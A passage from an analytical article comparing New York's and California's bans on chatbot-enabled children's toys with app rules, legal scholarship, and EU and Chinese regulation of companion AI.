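However, New York's bill may also have a gap. It bans anyone from selling a chatbot toy, but its enforcement section mentions only an "operator", meaning someone who operates or provides the AI companion in the toy. The State Senate's first version, from March, let the attorney general sue any person or company that broke the ban. A shop that only sells the toy could now argue that it isn't an operator, although a court might decide that selling the toy counts as providing the companion.

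New York also restricts apps. A 2025 law requires companies that run AI companions to look for signs of suicidal thoughts (WSHU, 2025). In October 2026 Hochul signed another law, banning a dozen "unsafe" features in companion chatbots for users under 18 from 1 January 2027. The chatbot may not suggest that it has emotions or a real relationship with the child, use flattery or encourage secrecy, according to *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026). *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* (LaCasse) reports that companies will have to check users' ages by more than one method. A violation can cost up to $25,000, according to *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (Xinhua, 2026).

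An app for ten-year-olds that complied with this law would lack much of what makes a companion seem human, but it would be legal. A toy with the same software would be illegal if the software had the three features in New York's definition.

### What reasons did lawmakers give?

Some of the lawmakers' statements concern the toy's form. State Senator Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored New York's ban, said there was no way a teddy bear or Barbie doll should have a chatbot in it (McDonough, 2026, *New York lawmaker wants moratorium on sale of AI chatbot-enabled kids’ toys*). In a written statement, Hochul warned of "dangerous chatbots disguised as toys" (Giella, 2026, *Five biggest toys banned for children in New York*).

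At a news conference, Hochul said that children were hearing harmful things from "a toy that you trust with your child" (Hughes (2026), in *Sale of AI-enabled children's toys to be banned in NY*). She was describing the parent's trust, which may affect supervision. A mother who would check on a child with a phone may leave the same child alone with a toy bear, so anyone is less likely to step in after a bad answer. This is a better argument for treating toys differently than the claim that children believe them more, which researchers have barely tested. But nobody seems to have measured how closely parents watch AI toys compared with tablets.

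Other statements are about age. The New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes’ Moratorium on AI Chatbot Toys Passes State Senate* (2026) describes a particular risk to children under five, who "cannot yet distinguish" AI from humans. Even if that is right, a four-year-old would have the same difficulty with a talking character on a tablet.

California's lawmakers relied more on the lack of standards for AI in toys. Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote SB 867, said in the California State Senate's *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor’s Desk* that the bill "hits the pause button" so that the state can get protections right. California already limits toxic substances and choking hazards in toys, and he wanted similar standards for the technology inside toys. The Senate passed the bill unanimously, and the Assembly passed it 74 to 1.

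The committee analysis provides little support for treating AI toys differently because of their physical form. Its three most serious cases are those of Raine, Florida teenager Sewell Setzer, and an autistic 17-year-old in Texas who withdrew from his family and lost about 20 pounds after growing attached to a chatbot. All three used chatbots that were not in toys. The evidence about toys comes mainly from adult testers, and the analysis never compares a toy with an app.

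Children Now, the advocacy group that sponsored the bill, told the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that young children may follow a conversational AI's recommendations even when the advice is wrong or harmful. It cited an exploratory study by Stefania Druga, Randi Williams and others of what children thought of devices such as Amazon's Alexa and Google Home. The study didn't test whether children would follow harmful advice, and the smart speakers it used are the kind of device that California's exemption was written for.

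The committee notes that teenagers with a chatbot app generally have access to the rest of the internet already, whereas a talking toy may be a small child's first contact with it. This is a good reason for stricter safeguards on products for small children, but it fits New York's age limit better than California's, since few 15-year-olds are new to the internet.

The argument about missing standards is hard to reconcile with SB 1119. The governor signed detailed safety rules for companion chatbots on the same day he banned them from toys. Without the ban, those rules would have covered a talking bear too. Lawmakers could reply that an app's time limits and parental settings may not be enough for a three-year-old who can't read a notice, and that the rules don't start until July 2027. Those reasons would justify a ban of a few months, or extra rules for toys, more easily than a four-year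 ban.

Neither state's ban requires anyone to write standards while it is in force. The first version of New York's bill required four state offices to report within four years on matters such as emotional attachment, effects at different stages of development and whether parents use parental controls. Legislators removed this study from the version they passed, although Gounardes's office was still describing one in June. Without a required study, legislators could know little more about the effects of these toys in 2032 than they do now.

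A more practical reason for singling out toys is that their audience is easier to identify. A company that runs an app has to work out which users are children, and some will lie about their age, while the maker of a plush bunny for toddlers already knows who will use it. The toy's form is therefore a rough substitute for an age check, and a ban on such toys can protect small children even if the form has no effect on what they believe.

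### Does a robot need its own law?

Legal scholars debated how to treat sociable machines well before language models. In *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw* (2015), Ryan Calo argued that three qualities make robots a new kind of problem for the law. Robots combine information with the ability to do physical harm, they can behave in ways their makers didn't predict, and people tend to treat them as social beings. Calo called the last quality "social valence" and mentioned soldiers who had put themselves in danger to save military robots.

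Calo thought the social pull of robots was strong enough to blur the line between people and objects, on which much of the law depends. For example, a court would normally treat a broken doll as property damage, but property damage may not describe what a child loses when a company switches off her talking robot.

Calo's theory gives only limited support for a separate law for toy bears. A bear without motors can't do physical harm in the way he had in mind. Chatbots without a body are now unpredictable and sociable, so two of his three qualities apply to an app as well as to a toy.

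Woodrow Hartzog proposed a less drastic remedy in *Unfair and Deceptive Robots* (2015). He agreed that people's attachment to robots can be exploited, but argued that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could deal with this under its existing power over unfair and deceptive business practices. He favoured light but steady regulation that would let the industry develop.

Under Hartzog's approach, a regulator would object to a bear that begged a child not to leave, whether it spoke through a toy's loudspeaker or in an app's speech bubble, but would have no reason to object to one that said goodbye politely. This approach is closer to SB 1119 than to SB 867. Gounardes's office notes that the FTC has opened an inquiry into seven chatbot developers, but such inquiries are slow, and a child may have stopped using a toy before one ends.

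### What opponents say

The Toy Association, which represents American toy companies, opposes moratoriums and wants governments to study the toys instead, according to The Dispute Index's *AI chatbot toy ban* (2026). It is also writing safety guidelines for toys with AI. Its argument has some force because a sales ban would make it harder to study how children use the toys at home, but scientists could still test prototypes and lend toys to families in other states.

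A study without a ban would leave the toys on sale while it was under way. Whether that is acceptable depends on how often the toys give children dangerous answers, which nobody knows. An industry also has less reason to finish its guidelines quickly if it can sell its products without them.

Some other states have regulated companion chatbots in general. The Toy Association's *AI Companion Chatbot Legislation Update* (2026) counted at least ten states that passed laws on these chatbots or similar technologies in 2026, including Colorado, Oregon and Georgia. A Maryland bill on AI toys failed, and Pluribus News' *New York passes 5-year ban on AI toys* mentions a federal bill.

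The Civil Justice Association of California, which campaigns against what it regards as excessive litigation, objected that SB 867's definition of a toy was too broad and unclear, and would lead to more lawsuits and inconsistent enforcement. At the time, the bill covered any product that the manufacturer designed or intended for play by children under 18. Legislators later lowered the age to 16 and added the word "physical", which addresses part of the objection. They also added "marketed", so the definition now covers products that a company advertises as toys even if it designed them for something else.

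The complaint has some merit. For example, the maker of a small desktop robot might market it to office workers, while a shop displays it in the window next to the dolls. The law doesn't make clear whose marketing counts, or how much of it has to be aimed at children.

The California Retailers Association asked lawmakers to hold a shop liable only if it knowingly sold a banned toy, but the final law doesn't include that condition. A shop can't easily tell whether a talking bear will remember a child the next day, so even a careful shop could break the law by accident. But a "knowingly" standard would reward shops for not asking what a toy remembers. Lawmakers could have required shops to make reasonable checks, such as getting a written statement from the manufacturer of what the chatbot remembers.

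### Toys for three-year-olds, labelled 16 to 18

Online listings make these definitions harder to apply. Many Amazon listings for AI toys for small children set the age range at 16 to 18, but California's definition of a toy stops at 16.

Sellers may have chosen an older age range for reasons other than avoiding the new bans. They already had a reason to do so before either state acted, because American law requires independent laboratory testing of products intended mainly for children aged 12 or younger. Some may also have filled in the form carelessly.

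The label probably wouldn't protect the seller in California. The law covers products that a company designed, marketed or manufactured for play by children under 16, so marketing alone is enough. A listing that shows a toddler hugging a bunny is marketing, whatever its age setting. The label could have helped a seller more under the June version of the bill, which referred only to the manufacturer's design or intention.

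New York uses the federal definition, which depends on whether the manufacturer designed or intended the toy for children aged 12 or younger. The manufacturer's age label doesn't settle this on its own. Officials consider the label only if it is reasonable, and they also consider the advertising and whether consumers generally see the product as meant for young children. It would therefore be hard for a manufacturer to avoid the definition by labeling a plush bunny for 17-year-olds.

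Labels could still make a difference for products that both adults and children buy, such as robotic pets. They also matter in practice, because a marketplace with millions of listings is likely to search for banned products by age setting. A marketplace that relied on this setting would miss mislabelled toys, which may be the ones that most need checking.

### Europe's rules on vulnerability and mental health

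Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act forbids AI systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation. The ban applies if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour and this causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The EU has no specific ban on companion chatbots in toys. Article 5 has applied since February 2025, and companies that break it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

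In its 2025 guidelines on this article, the European Commission gives the example of a toy that encourages children to attempt increasingly risky challenges, such as climbing furniture or handling sharp objects, for digital rewards. An app that set a child the same challenges would break the same rule.

Kumma's answer about matches would be a much weaker case because the bear was replying to a question, included a warning and offered no reward for striking a match. A regulator would have to show that a single answer exploited the child's age and materially distorted her behaviour. Article 5 seems better suited to a toy that repeatedly encourages a child to do something dangerous than to one that occasionally gives her information she shouldn't have.

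Europe's new Toy Safety Regulation treats toys separately. Manufacturers must assess a toy's hazards before selling it, including risks to children's mental health if the toy is digital. The assessment could cover a talking bear that makes a child feel guilty for leaving, even if the bear never says anything explicit. The regulation has been in force since January 2026, but manufacturers don't have to comply until August 2030.

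European toy law covers products meant for children under 14 to play with, but excludes interactive software such as computer games. So a cartoon bear in an app would not need the toy assessment, just as it is not covered by California's ban. Unlike that ban, European law would still let a company sell the physical bear if it dealt with the risks.

### China's rules on humanlike services

China regulates simulated relationships regardless of the device. In December 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, proposed rules for AI services that imitate human personality and interact with people emotionally through text, images, sound or other means. The final rules took effect in July 2026. They forbid companies from offering minors virtual partners or relatives, whether in an app or a toy.

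A bear that calls itself a friend might not count as either. A toy that speaks in a parent's cloned voice, like the bunny Mortimer described, would be closer to a virtual relative, and an app with the same voice would raise the same problem.

Applying one rule to every device prevents a company from moving a banned chatbot from a bear to a tablet and selling it to the same child. But some safeguards still suit a screen better. The Chinese draft proposed reminding users to stop after two hours of continuous use, for example with a pop-up window, which a toy without a screen can't display.
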